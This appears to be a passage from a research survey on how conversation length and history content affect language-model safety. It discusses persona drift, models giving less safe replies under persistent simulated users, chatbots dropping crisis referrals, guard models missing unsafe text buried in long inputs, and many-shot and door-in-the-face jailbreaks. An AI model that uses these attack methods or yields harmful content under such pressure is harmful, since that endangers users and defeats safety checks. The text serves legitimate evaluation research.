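Using the same conversations at every length removes only the bias caused by changes in which conversations are included. A longer portion of a conversation still has different content as well as more tokens, so the result is the effect of these particular histories. Isolating the effect of token count requires padding the conversations with filler.

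### Who writes the history

In a scripted history, the researcher writes the user's messages in advance and the model under test writes the replies, as in Jamil and Schmitt's medical conversations. Every model receives the same messages, and the user can neither leave nor become more skilful. However, the messages don't depend on the replies, so the user may repeat a question that the model has just answered. In *TurnFlow*, a test of how well models keep track of changing requests, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) object to scripts for this reason and argue that a test should use simulated users who react.

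In a replayed history, the model under test receives a finished conversation and writes only the reply that researchers score. All models then read the same text, which can come from real people, but it may include replies that the model under test would never have written. Replay also can't show how the user would have responded to different replies. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), for example, changes the model's earlier replies in finished conversations but keeps the user's messages, to find out how much the model's own words affect the outcome. The paper notes that this leaves out any effect that works through the user.

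In a live history, a simulated user reads each reply and responds to it. This comes closest to ordinary use, but two models may face quite different users by turn 10. Chen and colleagues found that an unconstrained simulator could drift from its scenario or reveal facts at the wrong time. In their design, one language model reads the reply, fixed rules decide what the user does next, and a language model then puts that decision into words. Replies with the same consequence for the user's task therefore lead to the same user action, even when they come from different models.

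Researchers can also combine these methods by storing a finished live conversation, cutting it at set lengths and attaching probes. Scripted messages with the model's own replies seem best for testing whether a model's answer to the same request changes with conversation length. Live users are better for estimating what a determined person could get out of a model, though that estimate combines changes in the model with changes in the user.

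### Refusals rise as a persona fades

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, ran a fixed panel on seven models: two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron, plus Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, and also ran without a persona. The user's messages came from two scripts, and the models wrote their own replies. One script was an interview with the character, with questions about childhood or favourite books. The other consisted of real users' requests for things like recipes and travel plans. Each script ran twice, in different message orders, so each model had 36 dialogues (nine conditions, two scripts and two orders).

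The dialogues ran for 102 turns, which is longer than 99.99% of conversations in WildChat. Luz de Araujo and colleagues cut each one at ten evenly spaced points, from no history to the full dialogue. They attached the same 450 questions to every cut. The questions came from XSTest, a test set that pairs harmful requests with harmless ones that look similar, such as how to "kill" a computer program. Branching the questions from shared dialogues made this practical, because a separate dialogue for every question would have required 16,200 long dialogues per model instead of 36.

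At the start, models with a persona refused fewer harmful requests than the same models without one. Their refusal rate then rose with conversation length. For both scripts, it was significantly higher at every later cut than with no history, and it approached or passed the rate of the models without a persona. Meanwhile, their replies fitted the persona less well. With the practical requests, the fit was significantly worse from about turn 7 and never recovered, while in the interviews the decline became significant only near the end.

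These two trends probably have the same cause. Playing a character had made the models more willing to answer harmful requests, and as the character faded, their default behaviour returned. For example, with no history, Gemma 3 27B playing Lestat answered a question about how to hurt someone, but it refused after 102 turns. A search for word patterns that distinguish persona replies from ordinary ones found 41% fewer after the full dialogues than with no history. Even the longest dialogue fitted into the context window, so the models could still read their persona instructions at the end.

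The models refused more harmless requests after long interviews than at the start, but fewer after long series of practical requests, so they did not simply become more cautious. The difference between the scripts remained when Luz de Araujo and colleagues compared dialogues with equal numbers of tokens, so one script producing longer text does not fully explain it.

The rise in refusals may overstate the gain in safety. An automated judge, which agreed with a human rater on 98% of a sample of 50, counted a reply as a refusal only if it explicitly declined. A joke or an evasion in the character's voice therefore counted as an answer. For example, when asked about shooting a politician, a model playing the bumbling manager Michael Scott talked about exposing the politician's failings, which isn't dangerous but doesn't count as a refusal. If models dodge in character early in a conversation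 and decline explicitly later, the refusal rate rises without any change in how much harmful content they provide.

### Safe replies fall under a persistent user

Salmani and Lewis found a large change in the other direction. Besides the 51-turn runs described earlier, in which a second copy of each model played the user, they made short runs that show when the fall happens. At each turn of these runs, the model wrote two replies, the simulated user answered each in two ways, and every branch continued this way. This produced 2,048 complete conversations after six turns, and they repeated it ten times for each combination of model and request.

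The first request asked for specialized medical advice and the second for information about building a weapon.

| Share of safe replies | Turn 1 | Turn 6 | Turn 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapon | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapon | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
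| Gemma-4-26B, weapon | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The share of safe replies drops by 39 to 57 points in the first five turns after the opening, and by only another 16 to 23 points in the next 45. If length itself were the main cause, most of the drop should come after turn 6, where nearly all of the text accumulates.

Survivorship cannot explain these figures, because every conversation ran to its full length. Selection on initial differences cannot explain them either, because all conversations with the same model and request opened with the same message. In four of the six rows, nearly every reply at turn 1 was safe, so the share of safe replies could not have fallen to 44% or less, however the conversations were selected, unless the replies themselves changed.

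Salmani and Lewis do not report whether any runs failed, but missing runs could not explain the fall either. For GPT-OSS-20B and the medical request, 250 of 2,500 conversations would have begun with an unsafe reply. With the model's behaviour unchanged, the safe share could have fallen to 28% only if about 2,150 conversations had gone missing, all of them safe.

The replies therefore did become less safe, but it isn't clear why. One possibility is that the simulated user, who kept adapting, became harder to refuse. To rule out a more aggressive user as the cause, Salmani and Lewis also ran their safety classifier on the user's messages. It judged a growing share of them safe, about half or more after roughly turn 20, while the model's replies continued to get worse. This rules out increasingly blatant requests, but the requests may still have become more effective, because a request that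 looks innocent is more likely to get an answer. Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that a message the classifier passes may still pursue the harmful goal indirectly.

The model's earlier concessions may also contribute to the change, and a fixed probe would help test this. Researchers could cut the stored conversations at turns 1, 6 and 51 and add the original request at each cut, in a separate branch. They could then compare conversations that already contained an unsafe reply with those that didn't, although this would reintroduce some selection.

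The study's 2,500 conversations per row make each percentage precise, but all of those conversations concern only two requests. A different pair of requests might have produced a much smaller fall, or none. Running more conversations about the same two requests would not help estimate how common the problem is.

### Why the two results are compatible

As conversations grew longer, models refused more harmful requests in *Persistent Personas?* but gave less safe replies in Salmani and Lewis's study. Both results can be right because neither study measured the effect of length alone. The conversation histories in *Persistent Personas?* contained interviews and recipes, while those in Salmani and Lewis's study contained dozens of attempts to obtain one harmful answer. A model that continues in the manner of the preceding text would probably respond differently to the two.

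The two studies also had different starting points. In the first study, a persona had lowered the refusal rate, so the rate could rise as the persona wore off. The models in the second study began with 85% to 100% safe replies and had little or no room to improve. The first study's refusal rate also differs from the second's rate of safe replies, since a reply can be safe without being a refusal.

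To find out which difference between the two designs matters most, researchers could ask the same models the XSTest questions after harmless histories and after histories of persistent pressure, each with and without a persona. Until someone does this, neither result supports a general claim that safety rises or falls with conversation length.

### When users decline help

Some behaviour arises only in response to what the user says, which makes it hard to test with unrelated probes. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, September 2026) reports on 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, 150 with each. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then declined every suggestion to contact a person or service outside the chat. After at most ten such messages, the user changed the subject to medieval history.

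Every conversation contained a referral to outside help, and in 99.7% of them it came in the first reply. The user could then decline up to ten times. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 repeated the recommendation after 0.01 of those declines, and Gemini 3.7 Flash after 9.94. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped recommending outside help after the first decline in at least half of their conversations. They were responding to what the user had just said, since a change at turn 2 can hardly be the result of conversation length.

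The script sent the next decline only if the last reply still contained a referral, so this part of the study is not a fixed panel. The script ended early in 1,852 conversations, and only 698 still had a referral after the tenth decline. Three chatbots account for 420 of those 698 conversations, and seven chatbots account for none. The main outcome, the number of declines that a chatbot withstood, avoids the survivorship bias that would affect an average over the replies at each turn, because every conversation contributes one number.

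The published figures show how large the bias could be. Those three chatbots (Gemini 3.7 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7) asked about the user's safety in only 2% to 11% of their replies during this phase, while most of the others asked in over 80%. If each chatbot had asked at its own average rate throughout, the overall rate would be about 76% with all 17 weighted equally, as at the first decline, but about 42% among the 698 conversations. The curve would make it look as if the chatbots had begun asking less often, although none had changed.

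Nepal and colleagues did not plot such a curve, but they did check one of their comparisons for a related problem. Chatbots that stopped referring sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support (a correlation of −0.80). Since the chatbots that kept referring contributed many more replies from later turns, they repeated the analysis with only the reply to the first decline. The correlation was still −0.74, so the unequal number of turns explains little of the correlation.

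After the change of subject, the script sent the same messages whatever the chatbot replied. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always dropped the referral at the first decline, but it returned to recommending outside help in 76% of its conversations after the subject had changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in under 5%. The study would have missed this difference if it had ended at the first reply without a referral, which is why a study should continue after an apparent failure. The comparison is still imperfect because some conversations entered this phase after one decline and others after ten.

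It is also unclear how persistent a chatbot should be, and Nepal and colleagues leave open how it should balance referrals against asking whether the user is safe. Gemini 3.7 Flash almost always repeated its referrals but rarely asked about safety, while the Claude models nearly always asked but seldom referred. They report that the newer version persisted less in all five pairs of consecutive versions they tested, a change that testing only first replies would have missed.

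The study's handling of missing replies is a useful model. Of 41,450 replies, 407 were empty, and 351 of these came from one chatbot, GLM 5.3, when it reached the limit on output length. An empty reply contains no referral, so it ended the phase as if the chatbot had given up. This happened in 12 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's 150 conversations. Leaving out those 12 raised its average from 9.33 declines to 9.75, which removes most of the apparent gap between this version and its predecessor, whose average rose only from 9.94 to 10.

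### Histories from real logs

Scripts and simulated users may miss what happens in real crises, so some researchers take conversation histories from real chat logs. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used conversations from 18 people who reported psychological harm, such as delusional thinking, linked to their use of chatbots. They selected 589 stretches of up to 20 messages and replayed them to current models, stopping at each user message to score the model's reply for behaviours such as endorsing a delusion. The model's replies were not added to the history, so one bad reply could not cause another.

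Moore and colleagues tested the effect of context by restoring some of the earlier conversation before each stretch. When they added 350 messages, or about 175 turns, GPT-5.4's rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. They kept only samples with exactly the required number of earlier messages, so that shorter histories would not count as long ones, but they kept every sample in the comparison group with no added messages. The 30.0% therefore includes short conversations, while the 41.1% comes only from conversations that had already lasted at least 350 messages.

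This change in the sample could in principle produce the whole increase. Suppose half of the samples came from conversations too short to supply 350 earlier messages, and GPT-5.4 failed on 19% of these and 41% of the rest, however many earlier messages were added. The rate would be 30% with no added messages and 41% with 350. The actual proportions may be quite different, but the sample did shrink, and for two of the study's 16 behaviours no samples remained at 350 messages. The self-harm measure began with only 40 stretches from six people, so losing one or two people could shift it noticeably.

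The remedy is to calculate the rate at zero added messages using only the samples that are also available at 350. Moore and colleagues compare the same stretches of conversation at every length for delusional behaviours as a group and for discouraging violence, but not for the self-harm figure. They also fitted a regression that adjusts for how often the chatbot had already shown the behaviour. In it, each additional 100 messages was associated with about 4 points more delusional behaviour and about 4 points less discouragement of harm, while sycophancy (flattering or excessive agreement with the user) showed no clear change. But the sample in the regression still changes with length, and the regression doesn't adjust for which conversation a reply came from, so it can't separate the effect of length from differences between conversations.

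The way Moore and colleagues chose the stretches could also bias the result in either direction. They looked for places where the original chatbot had behaved badly after reading the whole earlier conversation. In some of these, the earlier conversation had probably contributed to the behaviour, so restoring it would tend to bring the behaviour back. But they also preferred stretches that made sense on their own, which should weaken the effect of restoring the earlier conversation.

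Even a panel with the same stretches of conversation at every length would describe only people who had talked to a chatbot for a very long time. That may be the right population for a study of delusional spirals, but it would be a mistake to apply the result to ordinary users, most of whom never have conversations that long.

### Borrowed voices and abrupt questions

Most of the chatbot messages in the *DelusionEval* logs came from GPT-4o. When another model is tested on these logs, they present replies it might never have written as its own. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that this could push a model into unrepresentative behaviour. *CONFETTI* (2025), a test of models that operate software through conversation, raises the opposite concern. Its histories contain correct replies, which a model could imitate, so scores at later turns may be too high. A borrowed history can therefore make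 a model look worse or better, depending on whose replies it contains.

The distortion probably differs by length, because longer cuts contain more borrowed text. If so, subtracting the result at one length from the result at another won't fully remove it. A model could appear to deteriorate over 100 turns when it is only becoming more like the model that wrote the borrowed text.

The best check is to give a model its own earlier conversations and see whether it repeats what it did. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports this check for GPT-4.1 in a task where the model follows instructions about 24 pieces on a board. On replay, the model made the same decision about whether to act in 95% of cases and selected the same piece in 86%. Some of the disagreement may have arisen because the replay presented the earlier conversation as a transcript inside a single message.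 Replay seems adequate for detecting large changes in a simple choice, but an effect of a few points could be an artefact. *Persistent Personas?* avoids the problem because each model wrote its own side of the history.

Fixed probes can also sound abrupt. For example, a probe might ask a vampire character about killing a neighbour after 100 turns about his childhood and favourite books. The sudden change might make the model drop its character and refuse, which would look like an effect of length. Comparisons with the empty cut are the most vulnerable to this error, because there the probe has no earlier conversation to interrupt. A comparison between 11 turns and 102 is safer, since the probe is abrupt in both.

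The two scripts in *Persistent Personas?* offer a partial test of whether an abrupt change of topic causes refusals. In the series of practical requests, users jumped from shortbread to the flat earth to heart health, so another unrelated question was not unusual. Refusals of harmful requests rose there too, which suggests that abruptness is not the main cause. Abruptness may still have contributed in the interviews, where refusals of harmless requests also rose.

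Abruptness matters more for requests whose meaning depends on the conversation, such as the medication questions in Jamil and Schmitt's scripts. For these requests, researchers can use the user's actual next message as the probe, as Moore and colleagues did, and vary how much of the earlier conversation the model reads. They should keep the recent messages that give the request its meaning the same at every length, so that only the older text changes.

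## Matching length and placing text to isolate token effects

Even in a fixed panel, a longer cut of a conversation has more tokens, more turns, different content, and more text between the system prompt and the reply. All four changed together when Moore and colleagues restored 350 earlier messages, for example. Length matching helps to separate their effects by comparing histories with the same number of tokens but different content.

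### A design with matched histories

The basic design puts the same probe to the model in four conditions:

1. with no history
2. after a neutral history, made of harmless text on unrelated subjects, with as many tokens as the original history
3. after the original history
4. with the neutral text placed after the probe instead of before it

Subtracting the no-history result from the neutral-history result gives the effect of length. Subtracting the neutral-history result from the original-history result gives the effect of content at that length. Moving the neutral text from before the probe to after it changes only the distance between the request and the reply, since the tokens and content stay the same.

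Moving the neutral text doesn't change the distance between the system prompt and the reply. That distance may matter for persona drift, and researchers could vary it by repeating the system prompt just before the probe. They could vary the number of turns by dividing the same neutral text into five turns or fifty.

Length and content may also strengthen each other's effects. The four conditions can't be used to detect this because they include the original content at only one length. In the invented example below, a researcher takes 2,000 tokens in which a user presses for a harmful answer and tests a model on them alone and with 18,000 tokens of neutral text added.

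| Refusal rate on harmful probes | 2,000 tokens in total | 20,000 tokens in total |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text only | 90% | 84% |
| 2,000 tokens of pressure, the rest neutral | 80% | 56% |

Length alone lowers the refusal rate by 6 points (from 90% to 84%), and pressure alone lowers it by 10 (from 90% to 80%). If the two effects simply added up, the rate with both would be 74%. It is 56%, and the difference is the interaction:

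interaction = (56 − 84) − (80 − 90) = −18 points

More than half of the 34-point fall therefore occurs only when both causes are present. Trimming the neutral text would recover 24 points and removing the pressure would recover 28, so either remedy would reverse most of the fall. Rates close to 0% or 100% can create or hide an interaction because they have little room to fall or rise further.

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) found something like this interaction in tests of 15 models. The models generally refused explicit harmful requests, but they refused less often when they had to infer the harmful aim from information scattered through the text, particularly in longer texts. Tests with harmless material suggested that the models could often combine the information, so they seem to have trouble recognizing that they should then refuse.

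### Why length might matter

One possible cause is position encoding, which represents where each token is relative to the others. In a long input, a question and the facts it depends on may be farther apart than in most of the text the model trained on. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They put filler between the facts and the question, then hid the filler from the model while keeping the original position numbers. The model could read only the words of the short version, but their position numbers had a long gap in the middle. With 30,000 hidden tokens, Llama-3.1-8B lost 21 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B lost at least 7.9 points on every task.

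Du and colleagues concluded that length alone hurts performance. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, found a similar loss on MMLU but disputes the conclusion. In Liu's main test, small models had to find a four-digit code in a long text. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B found the code 96–99% of the time when the filler was visible and 48–54% when it was hidden. Hiding text creates a jump in positions that ordinary input never contains, so the resulting loss doesn't measure the effect of ordinary length. The experiments still show that position affects behaviour.

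Liu's objection doesn't apply to all the evidence, because Du and colleagues also used visible essays as filler. With 26,250 tokens of essays, Mistral-7B's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 70.6% to 35.5%. The difference in tasks may explain the disagreement. Finding a code is easier than reasoning with the facts one has found, and Liu accepts that length may still harm reasoning. It is unclear which task a refusal resembles more. Recognizing an explicit harmful request may be closer to finding a code, while inferring a hidden aim may be closer to solving a mathematics problem.

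Another candidate is the way models distribute attention. To produce each token, a model gives every earlier token a score and converts the scores into shares that add up to one:

share on the relevant text = e^s ÷ (e^s + the sum of e^score over all other tokens)

Here s is the score of the relevant text, treated as a single token. Suppose that e^s is 100 and that each token of filler contributes 0.01. Halving the share would then take 10,000 tokens of filler, but only one competing token with the same score as the relevant text. So the content of the added text could matter much more than its amount.

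Liu's results fit that account. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% when the added text consisted of statements in the same format as the one with the code, some of which gave a different code for the same item. Across 126,473 trials with five models, attention on the right statement accounted for 35–58% of the variation in how much the model's confidence in the right answer fell, while length accounted for only 2–8%. Length may have accounted for so little partly because the texts in that analysis ranged only from 512 to 2,048 tokens. Liu measured attention without altering it, so the result is a correlation.

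In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) altered attention in guard models, which are separate classifiers that label text as safe or unsafe. They lengthened short unsafe passages either by surrounding them with Wikipedia text or by repeating them. As the texts grew from about 250 to 32,000 words, the share of unsafe texts that the guards caught fell from 76.0% to 25.1% with Wikipedia text, but only from 85.4% to 67.5% with repetition. Most of the loss with Wikipedia text therefore came from the unsafe passage becoming a smaller part of the text.

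Chen and colleagues then intervened in six of the guards. When they removed everything except the unsafe passage, detection rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they kept an equal amount of random filler instead, it fell to 24.0%, so shortening the text was not enough by itself. Strengthening attention to the unsafe passage in a few selected parts of the model raised detection by up to 6.4 points, while the same change in randomly chosen parts had almost no effect. Attention therefore contributes to the failure, but this adjustment recovered only a small part of the loss. A guard that labels text may also behave differently from a chatbot that decides whether to answer it.

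Models also tend to use material in the middle of a long text less than material at its beginning or end. Researchers found this by moving the same information to different positions, so the effect of position on behaviour is causal, although the mechanism inside the model is less clear. Position can't explain all of the losses in the study by Du and colleagues, who put the facts at the beginning or the end. Even when the facts were right beside the question, 30,000 tokens of blank space before them lowered accuracy by up to 20%.

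Finally, models may handle long inputs badly because they were trained mostly on short ones. Du et al. and Hadeliya et al. both suggest this, but neither tested it by training otherwise identical models on short versus long texts.

None of these mechanisms makes forgetting inevitable. Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, gave two models 12 facts or rules and then added 400 to 800 words of distracting text at every turn. GPT-4o still had all 12 right after about 140 turns, and a DeepSeek model after 200. However, the models kept summarizing the conversation, and GPT-4o often restated the facts word for word. The context therefore usually contained a recent copy, so the test provides little evidence about facts that appear only once, at the start.

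### Padding agent tasks with up to 200,000 tokens

Hadeliya and colleagues added padding to AgentHarm, a test in which models use simulated software tools to carry out harmful or harmless tasks. They used the easiest version of its 44 public tasks, with step-by-step instructions and a hint about which tool to use first, so that poor planning would not be the main reason for failure. The padding took four forms:

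- random tokens
- fiction
- Wikipedia and textbook material related to the type of task
- descriptions of other tasks, which the model was supposed to ignore

Random tokens lowered Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate on harmful tasks and raised GPT-4.1-nano's from about 5% to about 40%, or from about 2 refusals to about 18 on 44 tasks. The other two models changed less. GPT-5's refusal rate stayed very high at every length tested, up to 150,000 tokens, and DeepSeek-V3.1's dipped slightly before jumping near the model's maximum length.

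In all of these refusal results, the padding came after the task. This resembles an agent whose tool results pile up after its instructions, but in an ordinary conversation the latest request comes last. When Hadeliya and colleagues put random tokens before the task instead, the performance of GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast on harmful tasks declined more slowly. They report this comparison only for task scores, not refusals, so the large shifts in refusal rates may not apply to a harmful request at the end of a long chat.

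Performance on harmless tasks also collapsed in some models. GPT-4.1-nano's score fell from 80% to 40% at 200,000 tokens, and most of Grok 4 Fast's fall to zero came between 50,000 and 100,000. DeepSeek-V3.1 lost only about 10 points. AgentHarm requires several tool calls, often in the right order, so a model has to keep going back to its instructions. When the instructions are behind a long stretch of random tokens, the model may lose track of a step or the whole task. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may cope better.

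A refusal is hard to interpret once a model can no longer do harmless tasks. It normally suggests that the model recognized a harmful request and declined it, but a model that has lost track of its task might also say it can't help, and an automated judge could count that as a refusal. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the extra refusals. A drop in refusals is equally ambiguous if the model can no longer complete the harmful task either.

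Researchers can make these results easier to interpret by counting refusals, completed tasks and failed attempts separately. They can also compare refusals of harmful and harmless tasks at each length:

discrimination = refusal rate on harmful tasks − refusal rate on harmless tasks

If padding raised refusals from 5% to 40% on harmful tasks and from 0% to 35% on harmless ones, discrimination would stay at 5 points. The model would refuse more often but would be no better at telling harmful tasks from harmless ones.

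In some runs, a model used at least one tool before refusing. These delayed refusals made up a larger share of all refusals at longer lengths, especially for Grok 4 Fast. A search for information may already have helped a malicious user before the model refuses. Hadeliya and colleagues also accessed the models through commercial services whose own filters may have blocked some requests, so a few of the refusals may not have come from the models.

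### Replacing earlier replies with neutral ones

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (September 2026) tested more directly how the content and length of a model's own earlier replies affect its final answer. In each conversation, a user revealed a task's details piece by piece, and the model's final answer received a score between 0 and 1. The experimenters replaced each earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages and had the model write a new final answer.

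Across 2,973 conversations with five models, this raised the average score by 0.027 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.041). It also made the histories much shorter, so either the content or the length could have caused the improvement. To separate them, the experimenters repeated "Acknowledged" until each reply had as many words as the original.

| Change to the earlier replies, 264 conversations | Average change in score (95% interval) |
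|---|---|
| One word in place of each reply | +0.069 (0.024 to 0.115) |
| The same word repeated to the original length | +0.068 (0.027 to 0.110) |
| Difference due to the extra words | −0.001 (−0.039 to 0.035) |

Restoring the length made almost no difference, so the content of the replies must explain nearly all of the average effect in these conversations. This is good evidence that a model's own words can affect its later answers, but it doesn't show that length is harmless at every scale. Each conversation had about five earlier replies of at most 1,000 tokens, far less text than in the padding experiments. The interval is also consistent with a length effect of almost 0.04 in either direction.

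The average effect is small because large effects in opposite directions partly cancel out. Neutral replies raised scores by 0.22 on tasks that required calling software functions, but lowered them by 0.13 on programming tasks, perhaps because a final program often builds on earlier drafts. On tasks graded only as right or wrong, 303 of 595 failures became successes and 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. Some of these switches would probably have happened in a simple rerun, since even with settings meant to remove randomness, only 43 of 60 selected interventions gave the same kind of result three times in a row.

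The study measures correctness, so it doesn't show whether earlier concessions make a model less likely to refuse. Researchers could use the same method to test this by replacing unsafe replies in a conversation with neutral text of equal length, then asking the original harmful question again.

### Harmless turns can change the answer

In *Is Length Really A Liability?*, Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026) varied the number of turns instead of adding one block of text. They asked three small models 999 yes-or-no questions from BoolQ, a test of factual knowledge, at turn 1, 6, 11, 16 or 21 of a conversation. The models could also answer "I don't know". Four kinds of conversation came before the question: procedural confirmations with no real subject, discussion of related topics, discussion that used invented terms, and attempts to mislead the model about the answer.

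After procedural confirmations, all three models gave more correct answers relative to wrong ones as the conversation grew longer. After misleading conversations, the effect of length differed by model. Qwen2.5-7B became less accurate and said "I don't know" less often, so it made confident mistakes more often. Phi-4-mini became slightly more accurate and said "I don't know" more often. DeepSeek-7B also said "I don't know" more often, but its accuracy did not change significantly.

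A test of only one of these models with one kind of conversation could have suggested that length helps, harms or makes no difference, depending on the model and conversation chosen. But Neergaard and colleagues did not match the conversations by tokens, so a longer conversation had both more turns and more text. Some of the improvement may also have little to do with knowledge. At turn 1, DeepSeek-7B answered 14% of questions correctly and 44% incorrectly, which is worse than guessing. A few earlier exchanges may just have helped it follow the format.

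Even one earlier turn can strongly affect whether a model complies with a request. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested a technique from social psychology in which someone makes a large request, is refused, and then asks for less. The 60 test requests were contentious but not dangerous. Each asked for an opinion on which institution of a given type was worst in a particular way, such as which advertising agency was most complacent about its problems.

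Nine models received each request in four conditions: with no earlier turn, after a harmless factual question on the same topic, after an unrelated request they would normally refuse, and after a larger version of the same request they would normally refuse. Each model had 600 conversations per condition, and a reply counted as compliance only if two automated judges agreed. The table shows four of the models.

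| Share of requests answered | No earlier turn | After a harmless question | After an unrelated refusal | After a related refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 11% | 44% | 66% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 59% | 41% | 35% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1% |

The figures for the harmless question come from a companion run, whose rates with no earlier turn were within about two points of those shown. A harmless question lowered compliance in all nine models, by 17.8 points on average. An unrelated refusal raised it in two models and lowered it in five. The related refusal led to more compliance than the unrelated one in every model, although the difference for Gemini 3.1 Pro was too small to distinguish from chance.

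One exchange adds little text, so token count probably doesn't explain changes this large. A study that compared these requests at turn 1 and turn 20 might find a large difference that had already appeared by turn 2. To measure the effect of length, researchers should compare long neutral histories with short neutral ones, as in the invented example, not only with no history.

The effect of the harmless question also depends on the request. When Jordan used requests from public tests that each model sometimes refused, a harmless first question made no difference or slightly raised compliance. Jordan also notes that the study did not test a harmless question on an unrelated topic. Neutral histories usually consist of such questions, so it is unclear whether they would have the same effect.

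### When filler fails as a control

Jordan's results show that harmless conversation is not necessarily neutral, and other kinds of filler have similar problems. Random tokens are easy to count and carry no message, but people rarely send them. GPT-4.1-nano did better on harmful tasks when the padding was fiction or related articles than when it was random tokens. A change in refusals after random tokens may be a response to strange input rather than to length.

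Ordinary text can be a poor control if it relates to the request. For disinformation tasks, Hadeliya and colleagues used related padding that included an article about propaganda, and they acknowledge that such text could raise refusals in some categories. They also padded prompts with task descriptions, including harmful ones, which could make a model more suspicious or cause it to confuse several instructions. A prompt full of harmful examples has a related problem, because each added example also adds tokens.

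Liu found that 4,096 tokens of ordinary neutral text lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's MMLU score from 59.1% to 57.5%, while the same amount of blank space lowered it to 36.0%. Du and colleagues had used blank space because they expected it to distract models least. The losses they measured with it may therefore partly reflect how unusual long runs of blank space are.

Even padding tokens, blank markers that software adds to make inputs equally long, may affect whether a model refuses a request. In an example from *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B refused to write hate mail when the input had up to 64 padding tokens but complied when it had 128. The example covers one request with one reply at each length, so it is a reason to test padding tokens but doesn't establish 128 as a threshold.

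A model may continue the pattern set by repeated filler. Repeating a single sentence did no harm in Liu's test, but the model only had to find a code. When dozens of earlier replies are just "Acknowledged", the model appears never to have given a proper answer, which could influence whether it answers or refuses the next request.

Rewriting the original text at the same length preserves more of its meaning but can introduce errors. *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?* (2026) examined whether shortening the record of a model's earlier reasoning also shortens its later output. One control paraphrased the record and kept its word count within 10% of the original. Successful runs fell from 68 of 69 to 59, so the paraphrase had changed more than the wording, and a comparison with that control can't isolate the effect of length.

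Texts matched for length can also differ in tokens if length is measured in the wrong unit. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* matched replies by word count, but text that repeats one word may take a different number of tokens than prose or code with the same word count. Hadeliya and colleagues adjusted the random padding to DeepSeek-V3.1's tokenizer, but not to every model's. Researchers should count tokens with the tokenizer of the model they are testing.

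Researchers can first test each filler at a short length. If 200 tokens already change the refusal rate, the cause is probably the filler's content or format. At the full length, they should use at least two quite different fillers, such as fiction and everyday conversation, and include harmless tasks to see whether the model still works. If refusals fall with both fillers while performance on harmless tasks holds up, that would be much better evidence of a length effect than a larger fall with random tokens alone.

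## Many-shot jailbreaking: more examples or more tokens

A many-shot prompt puts a long series of invented exchanges, in which an assistant gives harmful answers, before a final harmful request. The test is whether the model then gives a harmful answer too. The exchanges, which researchers call shots or examples, are the history, and the final request is the probe. Earlier versions used only a few examples, but the longer context windows of 2023 made room for hundreds.

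Dropout can't explain the results of these tests, because the researcher decides how many examples the model reads and scores its reply to every prompt. But each example also adds tokens, so harmful replies may become more common because of what the examples contain or because of how long they make the prompt.

### A power law in the number of examples

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, ran most of their tests on Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023. They used the same final requests at every length and describe no step that removed requests the model had answered. With one to four examples, fewer than 1% of replies were harmful in each of four request categories. With 32 examples, the rates ranged from 4% to 18%, and with 205, from 39% for violent or hateful content to 73% for deception. Every published percentage is a multiple of 1/256, so each category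 probably had 256 requests, with one try at each.

Anil and colleagues also measured the probability that the model assigned to a particular harmful reply, which can reveal a change long before the model gives such a reply. They found a power law:

−(average log-probability of the harmful reply) = C × n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples and K is a floor that the curve approaches. If K is zero, the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes. C sets the line's height, or intercept, and α sets how steeply it falls. (*A different power law, fitted in* *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), concerns repeated attempts at the same request.)

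Suppose C is 8, α is 0.5 and K is zero. For a single request, the probability of the harmful reply would be 0.03% after one example, 14% after 16 and 61% after 256. If safety training doubled C to 16, an attacker would need four times as many examples to reach the same probability. Training that reduced α to zero would make extra examples useless.

Anil and colleagues found that safety training mostly raised the intercept and left the slope almost unchanged, even when they trained models to respond safely to many-shot prompts. After such training, the attack still works but needs a longer prompt, so the training may be enough if the context window is short.

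"Many-shot Jailbreaking" attributes the attack to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input without any change to its weights. Performance on six tests unrelated to the attack, including trivia and logic questions, also followed power laws as the number of examples grew. Larger models learned faster from examples, and the attack's power law was also steeper for them.

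The power law alone can't rule out an effect of length, however. If every example has m tokens, the total is T = m × n, and the same curve becomes:

C × n^(−α) = (C × m^α) × T^(−α)

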